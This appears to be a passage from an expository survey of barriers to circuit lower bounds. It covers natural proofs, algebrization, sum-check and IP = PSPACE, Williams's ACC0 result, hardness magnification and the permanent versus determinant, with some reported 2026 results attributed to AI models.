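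1. Suppose some property is constructive, large and useful against P/poly. By constructivity there is a test T that reads a truth table and decides in time polynomial in N whether the function has the property.
2. Give T the table of a function from the pseudorandom family. One can build the key into a circuit, so this function has polynomial-size circuits. By usefulness, T rejects the table whatever the key, once n is large enough.
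3. Give T a truly random table instead. By largeness, T accepts it with probability at least 1/Nᶜ.
4. T therefore accepts random tables more often than pseudorandom ones, by a margin of at least 1/Nᶜ, and runs in time polynomial in N. A strong pseudorandom family is one that no such test can detect, so the property cannot exist.

For example, suppose n = 10 and c = 1, ignoring that step 2 only holds for large n. T would accept about ten or more of 10,000 random tables on average, but none of 10,000 pseudorandom tables.

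### How strong the pseudorandom functions must be

T sees the entire truth table and may run for 2^(O(n)) steps, where O(n) means at most a constant times n. Security against polynomial-time attacks, the usual minimum in cryptography, is therefore not enough. The functions need keys much longer than n, because T could detect them if it had time to try every key.

Razborov and Rudich build such functions from a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches k random bits into 2k bits that look random. They adapt a construction by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. The function applies G to a k-bit key and keeps the left or right half of the result, depending on the first input bit. It then applies G to that half, uses the second input bit to select a half again, and continues for n rounds. The output is the first bit of what remains. Each output takes only n applications of G,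 so the function has polynomial-size circuits.

All the possible choices form a binary tree, which has 1,023 branching points when n = 10. Suppose a test can distinguish the resulting table from a random one. Starting at the root, we can replace G's output with fresh random bits at one branching point after another, until the pseudorandom table becomes truly random. At least one replacement must change the test's acceptance rate by at least 1/1,023 of the total change. With everything else held fixed, the same test then distinguishes a single output of G from random bits.

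The hardness of G is the smallest number S for which some circuit with at most S gates distinguishes G's output from random bits with a margin of at least 1/S. The theorem assumes that, for some constant ε > 0, some generator with polynomial-size circuits has hardness at least 2^(k^ε). For example, with ε = 1/3 and a million-bit key for a function of ten input bits, the generator would have hardness at least 2¹⁰⁰, while a test taking N³ steps would take only 2³⁰ steps.

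The evidence for this assumption comes mainly from number theory. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold built functions that no test can detect in 2^(O(n)) steps, unless algorithms can factor k-bit numbers and compute discrete logarithms in 2^(k^ε) steps for every ε > 0. (A discrete logarithm is the exponent a in an equation gᵃ = x modulo a prime.) Aaronson wrote in 2017 that the best known algorithms for both problems take roughly 2^(k^(1/3)) steps.

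### Algorithms that would remove the assumption

An algorithm that factored in 2^(k^(1/10)) steps would be a major advance, but the barrier could still rest on the hardness of factoring, with a smaller ε and longer keys. Factoring would stop supporting the assumption only if the exponent grew more slowly than every fixed positive power of k. Even then, other candidates would remain, including one based on the difficulty of solving systems of linear equations with errors. Refuting the assumption would require breaking every pseudorandom generator that has polynomial-size circuits.

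A sufficiently fast SAT algorithm would do this. Whether some k-bit seed makes G produce a given 2k-bit string is an NP question, so it can be translated into a 3-SAT formula. The answer is always "yes" for G's own outputs, but for a random string it is "yes" with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For example, if 3-SAT with m variables took only 2^((log m)²) steps, this attack would succeed against every generator, and the barrier would disappear even though P might still differ from NP.

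A running time of 2^(o(m)), where the exponent grows more slowly than m, is not enough by itself, because the formula needs variables for the gates of G as well as for the seed. Suppose the seed has 1,000 bits and G has a million gates, so the formula has about a million variables. An algorithm that takes 2^(m/log m) steps is subexponential, but here it would need about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, whereas trying every seed takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If G had a k-bit seed and only about k gates, an attack taking 2^(k/log k) steps would be faster than trying every seed, but G could still have a hardness of 2^(k^0.9).

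So the subexponential 3-SAT algorithm in the claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't by itself remove the natural proofs barrier. It also doesn't seem to threaten encryption in use. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Ryan Williams asked OpenAI about this early on, and that the company had checked and was reasonably sure the result broke nothing.

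According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), Google published a new factoring algorithm in November 2026, which Aaronson considered important in theory but useless for breaking encryption. He was also virtually certain that AI laboratories had unpublished results that would break some cryptography now in use, though he said this fell far short of a fast factoring method. By 28 November, nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA, the widely used encryption system that depends on factoring. Practical attacks matter less to the natural proofs barrier than how the running time of factoring grows, so even an impractical algorithm could weaken the evidence for the barrier's hardness assumption.

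### How natural proofs defeat themselves

People who try to prove that P ≠ NP usually also believe that factoring and discrete logarithms are hard. A natural proof against P/poly would refute that belief, because its test for hard functions could be used to solve these problems faster than anyone expects. In Aaronson's quantitative version, a natural proof that these problems take at least t(n) steps would also show that they take at most about 2^(t⁻¹(n)) steps, where t⁻¹ is the inverse of t. So t can be at most half-exponential, meaning that t(t(n)) grows at most exponentially.

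Avi Wigderson noticed that for discrete logarithms this argument needs no unproved assumption. Suppose there were a natural proof that computing them requires circuits of exponential size. They would then also be hard for typical inputs, because multiplying any input x by a random power of the base g turns it into a random instance. That is enough to build a strong pseudorandom generator. But the property used in the proof would break the generator, which would give circuits for discrete logarithms smaller than the proven lower bound. So no such natural proof exists, whether discrete logarithms are hard or easy.

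Razborov and Rudich found another unconditional case, for weaker circuits. Noam Nisan had constructed functions that look random to every basic constant-depth circuit, but that constant-depth circuits with parity gates can compute. A basic constant-depth circuit can carry out the test in the original parity proof on a function's truth table. Because of Nisan's functions, tests this simple cannot prove lower bounds against circuits with parity gates, so Razborov and Smolensky needed a more complicated property for those circuits.

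The barrier also matches where progress on lower bounds stopped. As far as anyone knows, strong pseudorandom functions first become possible with threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough, as in a neural network. Constant-depth circuits of threshold gates can compute Naor and Reingold's functions, and researchers have no strong lower bounds against these circuits. Researchers have no candidate pseudorandom functions for constant-depth circuits with gates that count modulo a number such as six, so a natural proof might still work against those circuits.

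But if P = NP, the barrier doesn't exist. The property of needing more than n^(log n) gates again serves as an example. A circuit with at most that many gates is a short proof that a function lacks the property, and it can be checked against the truth table in time polynomial in N. If P = NP, a program could therefore also decide the property in polynomial time in N, which would make the property both natural and useful. So an unconditional proof that no natural property is useful against P/poly would also prove P ≠ NP.

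### Giving up a little largeness

To get past the barrier, a proof can use a property that is rare or one that is hard to check. Chow (2008), in *Almost-Natural Proofs*, showed that the largeness condition needs to be weakened only slightly. The theorem still holds if the property covers only a fraction 2^(−n^d) of all functions, for any constant d. But under the same assumption about pseudorandom generators, Chow found a constructive property that is useful against P/poly and covers a fraction 2^(−q(n)), where q grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

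He calls the property discrimination. If a function f has 1,024 input bits, each of its inputs is the truth table of some function of ten bits, so f can serve as a test of such functions. It is discriminating if it outputs 1 on at least 1/1,024 of its inputs and outputs 0 on the truth table of every function that a small circuit can compute. The definition extends to larger sizes, with "small" meaning below a fixed polynomial. Discriminating functions with polynomial-size circuits would give a natural useful property, which the Razborov–Rudich theorem rules out. Discriminating functions therefore have no polynomial-size circuits, which makes discrimination itself a useful property.

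After hearing Chow's talk, Salil Vadhan suggested a simpler example. A function has the property if it computes SAT on its first m input bits whenever the other bits are all 0. It can take any values on the remaining inputs. With n = 10 and m = 4, this fixes 16 entries of the truth table and leaves 1,008 free, so one function in 65,536 has the property. If SAT is hard enough, then for suitable m, no function with the property has polynomial-size circuits.

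Both examples assume hardness that already implies P ≠ NP, so they bring us no closer to proving it. But they do show that a property useful against P/poly can resemble a property of random functions. In a discriminating function, only a vanishing fraction of the table's entries are forced to be 0.

A proof that avoids largeness may still be hard to find. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) calls the largeness condition a major objection to the barrier, but gives some evidence that largeness could be inherent in circuit lower bounds. The paper compares two kinds of generator. For the first kind, no proof system under study has a short proof that any particular string is not an output. For the second, no efficient procedure can check proofs of this for a large share of strings. Proving a circuit lower bound amounts to proving that one truth table is not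 an output of a generator that maps small circuits to their truth tables. If every generator of the second kind were also of the first, a proof about one table would always lead to checkable proofs about many. The paper proves only part of this connection.

### Giving up constructivity

At the end of their draft, Arora and Barak give a personal view that favours the other way out. They expect a lower bound for a natural problem to apply to random functions as well, so they look for properties that are hard to check. László Lovász used topology to calculate the exact number of colours needed for each graph in a highly symmetrical family, although nobody knows an efficient way to do this for graphs in general. So a property that is hard to check in general can still be manageable for a well-chosen object. Arora and Barak write that researchers had hardly worked on circuit lower bounds since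 Razborov and Rudich's result, and they hope future researchers will treat the theorem "as a guide rather than as a big obstacle".

Williams (2012) limited this hope in *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization*. He proved that NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits if and only if some polynomial-time algorithm, for infinitely many table lengths, accepts at least one table and rejects every table that a small circuit can compute. The same equivalence holds for most weaker circuit classes that people study. For EXP, the deterministic version of NEXP, one direction is easy because the algorithm can compute the table of one hard problem and accept only that table. For NEXP, the algorithm can't compute the table directly, so Williams needed a new argument.

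Every circuit lower bound for NEXP therefore implies that a constructive and useful property exists, even if the proof doesn't seem to use one. A proof can still reason as Lovász did, with a property that is hard to check, but using such a property doesn't rule out an efficient test. Of the three conditions, such a lower bound can avoid only largeness. Relaxing constructivity may not help much elsewhere either. Rudich showed that, under a stronger assumption about pseudorandomness, the barrier also covers properties for which membership merely has short, checkable proofs.

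### Learning algorithms from natural proofs

In 2016 Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova showed in *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* how to turn the test that a natural proof provides into an algorithm that learns an unknown function. The algorithm can query the function on any input and must produce a circuit that agrees with it on nearly all inputs.

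The learning algorithm deliberately builds a pseudorandom generator that fails. The generator evaluates a scrambled version of the unknown function f on many overlapping selections of bits from a short seed, and the algorithm treats the resulting string as a truth table. If f has small circuits, so does every function whose table the generator produces. The natural property therefore rejects all of these tables but accepts many random ones, which breaks the generator. The standard security proof for this kind of generator converts any test that breaks it into a circuit that predicts f on most inputs. That proof is usually used to argue that the generator is secure when f is hard. Here f is easy and the natural property is such a test, so the algorithm runs the conversion to obtain the circuit.

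The Razborov–Smolensky lower bounds give a suitable natural property for constant-depth circuits with parity gates. Carmosino and his coauthors used it to obtain the first quasi-polynomial-time learning algorithm for these circuits, with a running time of roughly n raised to a power of log n. Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Nisan had achieved a similar running time much earlier for constant-depth circuits without parity gates, using only randomly chosen examples. A natural proof against P/poly would extend such learning to every function with polynomial-size circuits, including pseudorandom functions, whose values nobody should be able to predict without the key.

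## Algebrization and the Boolean lower bounds that got past the barriers

Around 1990 complexity theorists learned to prove theorems that fail relative to some oracles. Their method replaces Boolean formulas with polynomials, and its best-known result is IP = PSPACE. Researchers later combined it with diagonalization to prove circuit lower bounds, using arguments that neither relativize nor count as natural proofs. Algebrization, the third barrier, explains why this combination has not settled P versus NP.

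### The sum-check protocol

Arithmetization turns a formula into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. AND becomes multiplication, NOT x becomes 1 − x, and x OR y becomes x + y − xy. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ becomes x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃. The polynomial and the formula agree on every true/false setting, but the polynomial also has values at inputs such as 5 or 20, where the formula is undefined. These extra values are useful because two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree on at most d inputs, so a false claim about a polynomial fails at almost every point.

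The sum of a formula's polynomial over all settings of its variables is the number of settings that make the formula true, which in this example is 5 out of 8. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in 1989, lets a polynomial-time verifier check such a sum with the help of an untrusted prover. It works for any low-degree polynomial, so a simpler one, x₁x₂ + x₃, can serve as the example. Its eight values over {0,1}³ add up to 6. The verifier does all arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101, so that it has a finite set of numbers to choose from.

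1. The prover claims that the sum is 6. It leaves x₁ as a variable X, adds up over x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, 2X + 2. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 4, add up to 6.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x₁, say 5. Since 2X + 2 is 12 at X = 5, the prover must now show that 5x₂ + x₃ adds up to 12 over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. It sends 10X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 11.
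3. The verifier picks 7 for x₂, where 10X + 1 is 71. The prover sends X + 35, whose values at 0 and 1 are 35 and 36.
4. The verifier picks 20 for x₃, where X + 35 is 55. It then computes x₁x₂ + x₃ at (5, 7, 20) itself, gets 35 + 20 = 55, and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed 7 instead. The correct polynomial 2X + 2 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send something else, such as 3X + 2. This agrees with 2X + 2 only at X = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover is left with another false claim, such as that 5x₂ + x₃ adds up to 17. The same happens in each round, until the verifier computes the last value itself and detects the false claim. A lying prover therefore succeeds with probability at most 3/101. With n variables, degree d in each and a prime p, the bound is nd/p, which the verifier can make tiny by using a large prime.

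A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its sum is 0, so the protocol gives interactive proofs of unsatisfiability. Fortnow and Sipser had conjectured that no such proofs exist.

### From sum-check to IP = PSPACE

Adi Shamir soon extended the protocol to all of PSPACE. In the game where two players take turns setting the letters of a formula, the first player wins if there is some value of x₁ such that for every value of x₂ there is some value of x₃, and so on, that makes the formula true. Kolokolova (2016), in *Complexity Barriers as Independence*, describes the translation. "For some value" becomes the sum of the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, and "for every value" becomes their product. The final number is nonzero exactly when the first player can force a win. (The prover also supplies a prime that does not divide it.)

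Each product can double the degree, so after n of them a message might need 2ⁿ coefficients. But x² = x when x is 0 or 1, so one can replace a polynomial p(x) with x·p(1) + (1 − x)·p(0), which has the same values at 0 and 1 but degree one. The protocol does this between rounds and adds checks that the prover has done it correctly. This puts PSPACE inside IP. The other direction is easier, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and work out the best prover's chance of success.

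If every machine is given an oracle A, the formulas can contain gates that query it, such as A(x₁, x₂, x₃). Nearly all of the protocol still works, since the prover is all-powerful and the verifier only compares the polynomials it receives. But the last step fails, as *Algebrization* (Comer and Duve, 2023) explains. The verifier has to evaluate the formula's polynomial at a random point such as (5, 7, 20), and the oracle only has answers for strings of 0s and 1s.

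### Lower bounds that avoid both earlier barriers

Sum-check also leads to circuit lower bounds. One of them concerns PP, the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time program answers correctly with probability above 1/2, however slightly. Counting satisfying settings is no harder than solving problems in PP. N. V. Vinodchandran proved that for every fixed k, some problem in PP has no circuits of size nᵏ. (The problem may change with k, so this doesn't put PP outside P/poly.)

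If PP has no polynomial-size circuits, the result follows immediately. If it does, small circuits can count satisfying settings. A prover in MA, the version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins, can then send a counting circuit, and the verifier can run sum-check with this circuit in the role of the prover. Sum-check catches a wrong circuit just as it would catch a lying prover. So every problem that polynomial-time machines can solve by counting is in MA. These problems include all those of the form "is there an x such that every y passes this test?" Ravi Kannan showed by diagonalization in 1982 that for every fixed k, some problem of this form has no circuits of size nᵏ. MA therefore contains problems without circuits of size nᵏ, and so does PP, because it contains MA.

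This proof does not relativize because it uses sum-check, and Aaronson confirmed that it doesn't by constructing an oracle relative to which PP has linear-size circuits. Kannan's diagonalization keeps the proof from being natural. Harry Buhrman, Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf had used the same combination in 1998 to show that the exponential-time version of MA is not contained in P/poly.

In 2007 Rahul Santhanam brought the bound for PP down to PromiseMA, a slight variant of MA that allows promises about the input. In the remaining case, counting needs circuits of some size s(n) larger than every polynomial. For k = 1, the proof pads each input to length about √s(n). Linear-size circuits for the padded problem have only about √s(n) gates, which is too few. But a circuit with s(n) gates is only quadratic in the padded length, so an MA prover can send it and the verifier can test it with sum-check.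 The verifier needs a promise that the padding has the right length, because s(n) may not be efficiently computable.

### The definition of algebrization

Santhanam's result raised the question of whether arithmetization and diagonalization were already enough to prove lower bounds for NEXP, or even to settle P versus NP. In 2008, Aaronson and Wigderson showed in *Algebrization* that they are not.

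An extension of an oracle A is a family of polynomials that agree with A on strings of 0s and 1s and have low degree in each variable. For instance, if the only two-bit string in A is 11, then Ã(x, y) = xy is an extension, and Ã(5, 7) = 35. By querying Ã, the verifier can get the number it was missing in the last step of sum-check.

An inclusion C ⊆ D algebrizes if Cᴬ ⊆ D^Ã for every oracle A and every low-degree extension Ã of A. A separation C ⊄ D algebrizes if C^Ã ⊄ Dᴬ for all such A and Ã. Only one side gets the extension, the one where extra power makes the statement easier to satisfy. Aaronson and Wigderson chose this definition over a more natural-looking symmetric one partly because it makes every relativizing result algebrize. They also didn't know how to prove IP = PSPACE with the extension on both sides, because a PSPACE machine could query Ã in ways that ignore its structure as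 a polynomial. For P versus NP, the choice of definition makes no difference.

IP = PSPACE algebrizes because the verifier can query Ã in the last step, and the rest of the protocol stays the same. The bounds for PP, PromiseMA and exponential-time MA also algebrize, since sum-check is the only non-relativizing part of their proofs.

To show that no algebrizing proof can establish P ≠ NP, we need an oracle A and an extension Ã with NP^Ã ⊆ Pᴬ. Let A be PSPACE-complete, as in the 1975 argument, and let Ã be its multilinear extension, the unique extension with degree at most one in each variable. Its value at any point is a sum of 2ⁿ terms, which a machine with polynomial memory can add one at a time. So NP^Ã is contained in PSPACE, which equals Pᴬ.

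Ruling out an algebrizing proof that P = NP takes more work. Baker, Gill and Solovay's oracle B hides a string that a machine can't find by asking about one string at a time, but a value of an extension can depend on many strings at once. For example, the value of a multilinear extension at (1/2, …, 1/2), multiplied by 2ⁿ, is the number of strings of length n in the oracle, so a single query would reveal whether there are any.

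Aaronson and Wigderson therefore allow degree two. Suppose a machine makes t queries to the extension and gets 0 each time. A multilinear polynomial has 2ⁿ free coefficients, one for its value at each string, and requiring it to be 0 at the queried points imposes only t linear equations. So some multilinear polynomial m is 0 at all t points and 1 on at least 2ⁿ − t strings. Let w be one of these strings. Multiplying m by the polynomial that is 1 at w and 0 at every other string gives a polynomial that is also 1 at w and 0 at every other string, and is still 0 at every point the machine queried.

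For example, suppose the machine queries the point (1/2, 1/2). The polynomial xy(4x + 4y − 4xy − 3) is 0 there, but it extends an oracle that contains the string 11 and no other string of length two. With n = 10, a machine that makes 1,000 queries leaves at least 24 strings that could be in the oracle, just as in the construction of B. The rest of that construction then works.

The barrier also covers NEXP versus P/poly and even superlinear circuit bounds for NP. Known methods gave such bounds for PromiseMA but not for NP, so the barrier matches where progress had stopped. Aaronson and Wigderson think arithmetization doesn't "open the black box wide enough". It starts from a small formula, but once it has the polynomial, it uses only the polynomial's low degree. They point out that a modest number of random values would in principle determine whether the original formula is satisfiable. The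 open question is whether an efficient algorithm can extract that information.

They also considered extending the oracle repeatedly, each time treating the extension's values as a new Boolean oracle. For P ≠ NP, no number of repetitions helps, because each new extension of a PSPACE-complete oracle is still in PSPACE. For NEXP versus P/poly, they could not rule out that two rounds would be enough.

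### Two repairs to the definition

Because of this asymmetry, a non-algebrizing conclusion might follow from algebrizing steps. Suppose somebody found a class C with algebrizing proofs that C ⊆ NEXP and that C ⊄ P/poly. Together they would prove that NEXP ⊄ P/poly, which does not algebrize. The definition doesn't exclude this, because C has the oracle A in the first proof and Ã in the second, so the two don't combine into one algebrizing proof. Nobody has found such a class, but the possibility is a serious gap in a barrier that is supposed to cover a whole style of argument.

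*An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova, 2009) closed the gap by replacing the definition with a list of axioms. It starts from an unpublished 1992 theory by Sanjeev Arora, Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani, which describes polynomial-time functions only by general properties, such as that they can be composed. Those properties hold for polynomial time with any oracle, so the theory proves only relativizing results. The paper adds an axiom, Arithmetic Checkability, which requires every NP problem to have a verifier that is an efficiently computable low-degree polynomial. The verifier accepts a proof when the polynomial is nonzero.

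Kolokolova's example is finding k points in a network with no links between them. Let x be 1 if two points are linked, and let y and z be 1 if the proof selects the first and second point, respectively. Then x + y + z − 3 is 0 only when the proof selects two linked points. The verifier is the product of these factors over all pairs, multiplied by factors that are 0 when the proof selects fewer than k points.

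Anything deduced from consequences of the axioms is also a consequence of them, so the gap disappears. IP = PSPACE and the bound for exponential-time MA follow from the axioms, while P versus NP is independent of them. This doesn't show that P versus NP is independent of ordinary mathematics, because the axioms capture little about computation. A stronger axiom, that a computation can be checked by looking at a few bits at a time, would leave almost no oracles to choose from, so settling a question from it would be about as hard as settling the question in the real world.

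The theorem NEXP = MIP, where MIP is the version of IP with several provers who cannot talk to each other, does not follow from Arithmetic Checkability. Aaronson and Wigderson counted it as algebrizing, but only by restricting NEXP machines to oracle queries of polynomial length. Kolokolova objects that this makes the machines much too weak, since relative to one oracle they can do no more than polynomial-time machines, contrary to the time hierarchy theorem. She also names the PCP theorem, which lets a verifier check proofs for NP by reading a constant number of their bits, as a result that algebrizes in neither sense. So non-algebrizing techniques already exist, though nobody knows how to use them to prove P ≠ NP.

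Barış Aydınlıoğlu and Eric Bach later proposed a simpler repair, affine relativization, which gives both sides the same multilinear extension. It too is closed under deduction. The restriction to multilinear extensions matters because they could prove IP = PSPACE relative to every such oracle, but it is unclear whether the result still holds when the degree is two.

### Missing strings

*New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (Chen, Hu and Ren, November 2025) shows further limits on algebrizing proofs. It builds on Missing-String, a problem that Nikhil Vyas and Williams used for relativization in 2023. The task is to output a string of length n that isn't on a given list of fewer than 2ⁿ such strings.

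An oracle can store such a list, and small circuits that query the oracle can compute every string on the list as a truth table. A machine that computes a function without small circuits must therefore produce a truth table that is missing from the list. If machines of some type can't find a missing string with few queries, then some list contains every string they produce, and their whole class has small circuits relative to the oracle that stores that list.

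For algebrization, one can prove lower bounds on queries using lower bounds on communication between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice gets the half of the oracle's truth table where the first input bit is 0, and Bob gets the other half. At any point x, the multilinear extension equals (1 − x₁) times a number Alice can compute, plus x₁ times a number Bob can compute. The two can therefore answer any query to the extension by exchanging a few bits, so a problem that requires a lot of communication also requires many queries.

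Missing-String itself is too easy for this, because Alice and Bob can tell each other how many of their strings come before a given string in alphabetical order and use binary search to find a gap. Chen and colleagues made the problem harder by combining the lists. Alice and Bob each have m strings, with m < 2^(n/2), and they have to output a string that differs from every combination of one of hers with one of his. The combination of two strings has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere, so 0011 and 0101 give 0110.

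There are at most m² combinations, fewer than 2ⁿ, so an answer always exists, and a random guess is usually right when m is small. But a random guess gives a different string each time, and a machine that defines a function has to produce the same truth table every time. A protocol that gives the same correct answer in most runs needs close to m bits of communication, about as much as sending a whole list.

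Three barriers follow. The first concerns exponential-time MA. Known proofs show that it is hard for infinitely many input lengths, but not for all large ones. Extending the result to all large lengths requires non-algebrizing techniques, even for the promise version. Proving even a superlinear circuit lower bound for randomized programs that run in time 2^(O(n)) also requires such techniques. Aaronson and Wigderson had a similar barrier for randomized exponential time, but only with extensions of degree two. The new barrier uses a multilinear extension, so it also applies to affine relativization.

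The third barrier concerns circuit size. Buhrman, Fortnow and Thierauf's lower bound for exponential-time MA stops just short of half-exponential size. Chen and colleagues showed that algebrizing techniques can't prove a larger bound for a natural subclass that contains the hard problem from one case of the earlier proof. They left open whether the same is true of the full class. They also wrote that every superpolynomial lower bound they know of for unrestricted circuits algebrizes.

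### Williams's lower bound for ACC⁰

In 2011 Williams proved a lower bound for a restricted class of circuits called ACC⁰. These circuits have polynomial size, a fixed number of layers, and AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that count modulo a fixed number such as six. Williams showed that NEXP has no ACC⁰ circuits, and he derived this result from an algorithm.

His general theorem is that if an algorithm can decide satisfiability for polynomial-size circuits with n inputs in 2ⁿ/n¹⁰ steps, only slightly faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs, then NEXP is not contained in P/poly. To prove it, suppose such an algorithm exists and NEXP nevertheless has polynomial-size circuits. Take any problem in which a "yes" answer has a proof that a machine can check in about 2ⁿ steps. Under these assumptions, one can check a "yes" answer faster, as follows.

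1. Translate the input into a small circuit E that describes an exponentially long 3-SAT formula, satisfiable exactly when the answer is "yes". Given the number of a bracket, which takes about n + 4 log n bits, E outputs that bracket.
2. A satisfying setting of this formula is exponentially long too. But Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson had shown that if NEXP has polynomial-size circuits, some satisfying setting is the truth table of a small circuit C. The new, short proof consists of C.
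3. Build a circuit D that takes the number of a bracket, uses E to find the bracket and uses three copies of C to look up its letters. D outputs 1 if the bracket is false. So C describes a satisfying setting exactly when D is unsatisfiable.
4. Run the fast satisfiability algorithm on D. D has about 2ⁿ·n⁴ possible inputs, so exhaustive search would save nothing. Dividing by n¹⁰ leaves about 2ⁿ/n⁶ steps.

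This contradicts the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, which shows by diagonalization that some of these problems have no proofs a machine can check that quickly. So the two assumptions can't both be true.

The same argument works for ACC⁰, with an extra step to make D an ACC⁰ circuit, and Williams found the algorithm it needs. The algorithm sets aside k of the n inputs, makes a copy of the circuit for each of their 2ᵏ settings, and joins the copies with an OR gate. The new circuit has n − k inputs and is satisfiable exactly when the old one is. Earlier theorems by Andrew Yao and by Richard Beigel and Jun Tarui convert any ACC⁰ circuit into a sum of products of inputs, followed by a table that gives the output for each value of the sum. If k is a small enough power of n, there are far fewer than 2^(n−k) products. The algorithm can then evaluate the sum on all 2^(n−k) settings together,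 one variable at a time, with about n additions per setting. This saves a factor of almost 2ᵏ, which exceeds n¹⁰ when n is large enough.

Williams's satisfiability algorithm avoids relativization. An algorithm that can only run a circuit and see its output has to try all 2ⁿ inputs, because a circuit with about n gates can output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. Williams's algorithm seems to avoid algebrization for the same reason, since the construction with degree-two polynomials shows that an algorithm limited to queries would still need 2ⁿ of them if it could also query an extension of the circuit's function.

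Diagonalization lets a proof avoid the natural proofs barrier by doing without largeness, the only one of the barrier's three conditions that a circuit lower bound for NEXP can escape. Avoiding the barrier was necessary only if ACC⁰ circuits can compute strong enough pseudorandom functions. Nobody has proved that they can, but Dan Boneh and four coauthors proposed candidates in *Exploring Crypto Dark Matter* (2018).

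A similar algorithm for all polynomial-size circuits would extend the result to P/poly, even if it could only distinguish circuits that never output 1 from circuits that output 1 on at least half of their inputs. Random sampling makes this easy, but the theorem needs a deterministic algorithm that takes at most 2ⁿ/n¹⁰ steps.

The subexponential 3-SAT algorithm announced in October 2026 would not be enough, because the formula encoding a circuit needs a variable for every gate, and a circuit may have n² gates or more. But it would help with linear-size circuits. Hamidreza Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola had already refined Williams's method to show that if the exponential time hypothesis is false, some problem solvable in exponential time with a SAT oracle has no linear-size circuits. If the announced refutation of the hypothesis stands, it also proves a new lower bound.

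### Hardness magnification and the locality barrier

Another approach starts from lower bounds that look almost within reach. In *Hardness Magnification for Natural Problems* (2018), Igor Carboni Oliveira and Santhanam showed that for certain problems, a weak lower bound would imply a very strong one. The following year, Dylan McKay, Cody Murray and Williams developed a version for the problem of recognizing simple truth tables. The input is a table with N = 2ⁿ entries, and the question is whether some circuit with at most, say, n² gates computes it. If this problem needs circuits with more than N^1.01 gates, then NP is not contained in P/poly.

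To see why, suppose that NP is contained in P/poly. An algorithm can read the table one entry at a time, storing only a circuit with at most n² gates that matches every entry so far. If the next entry doesn't match, the algorithm looks for another circuit within the same size limit that agrees with the old one on all earlier entries and also gives the new one. If there is none, the answer is "no". The search must decide whether there is a circuit such that every earlier entry agrees, and polynomial-size circuits for NP also yield polynomial-size circuits for questions of this form. Each update therefore takes polynomially many gates in n, so all N updates together need far fewer than N^1.01 gates once n is large.

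Nobody has proved a bound of N^1.01 on unrestricted circuits for any problem in NP. But similar theorems hold for weaker types of circuit, where researchers had already proved bounds of the required size for other problems. It was also unclear whether the natural proofs barrier applied, since magnification works for special problems like this one and not for random functions.

In 2020 Lijie Chen, Oliveira, Santhanam and three coauthors explained why the last step was so hard, in *Beyond Natural Proofs*. Each update in the procedure above depends on only a few bits, which describe the current circuit, the position in the table and the next entry. If circuits may contain local gates, which have few inputs but can compute any function of them, then one gate per output bit can carry out an update. A circuit of nearly linear size therefore solves the problem, whether or not NP is contained in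 P/poly. This means that a proof of the missing lower bound can't remain valid when local gates are allowed, because the bound is then false. Chen and his coauthors found that the existing proofs for weaker circuits do remain valid, including proofs that fix most of the input bits at random. These methods therefore can't supply the missing bounds, even where they already give bounds of the required size for other problems.

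## Algebraic circuits: barriers tested by proofs of VP ≠ VNP and a bound on matrix multiplication

In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, in which circuits add and multiply numbers instead of combining true/false values. Complexity theorists came to see it as an easier first step toward the original question, and they proved barriers for it too. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, produced by an AI model, that appears to settle the algebraic question. A day later OpenAI released a lower bound for matrix multiplication, another problem where researchers had proved limits on their own methods. In both cases, we can now compare the barriers with the proofs that followed.

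### The determinant and the permanent

An algebraic circuit combines variables and constants using addition and multiplication gates. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. If the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10. For larger matrices, both combine products that contain exactly one entry from each row and each column. The determinant subtracts half of these products, while the permanent adds them all. A 13 × 13 matrix has 13! such products, which is more than six billion.

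Gaussian elimination computes the determinant without adding up all the products. It subtracts multiples of one row from another until every entry below the diagonal is 0. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second leaves the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2), and the determinant is still −2. But the permanent has changed from 10 to −2, so this shortcut doesn't work for permanents.

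In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes the two classes. VP contains the families of polynomials with polynomially many variables, polynomial degree and polynomial-size algebraic circuits. The determinant is in VP because Berkowitz's algorithm computes it without the divisions that Gaussian elimination needs.

VNP contains the sums of a VP polynomial over all 0/1 settings of some extra variables. The permanent can be written this way by using the extra variables to select entries of the matrix. The polynomial inside the sum is the product of the selected entries if there is exactly one in each row and column, and 0 otherwise. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), only two of the 16 possible selections contribute, and the sum is ad + bc.

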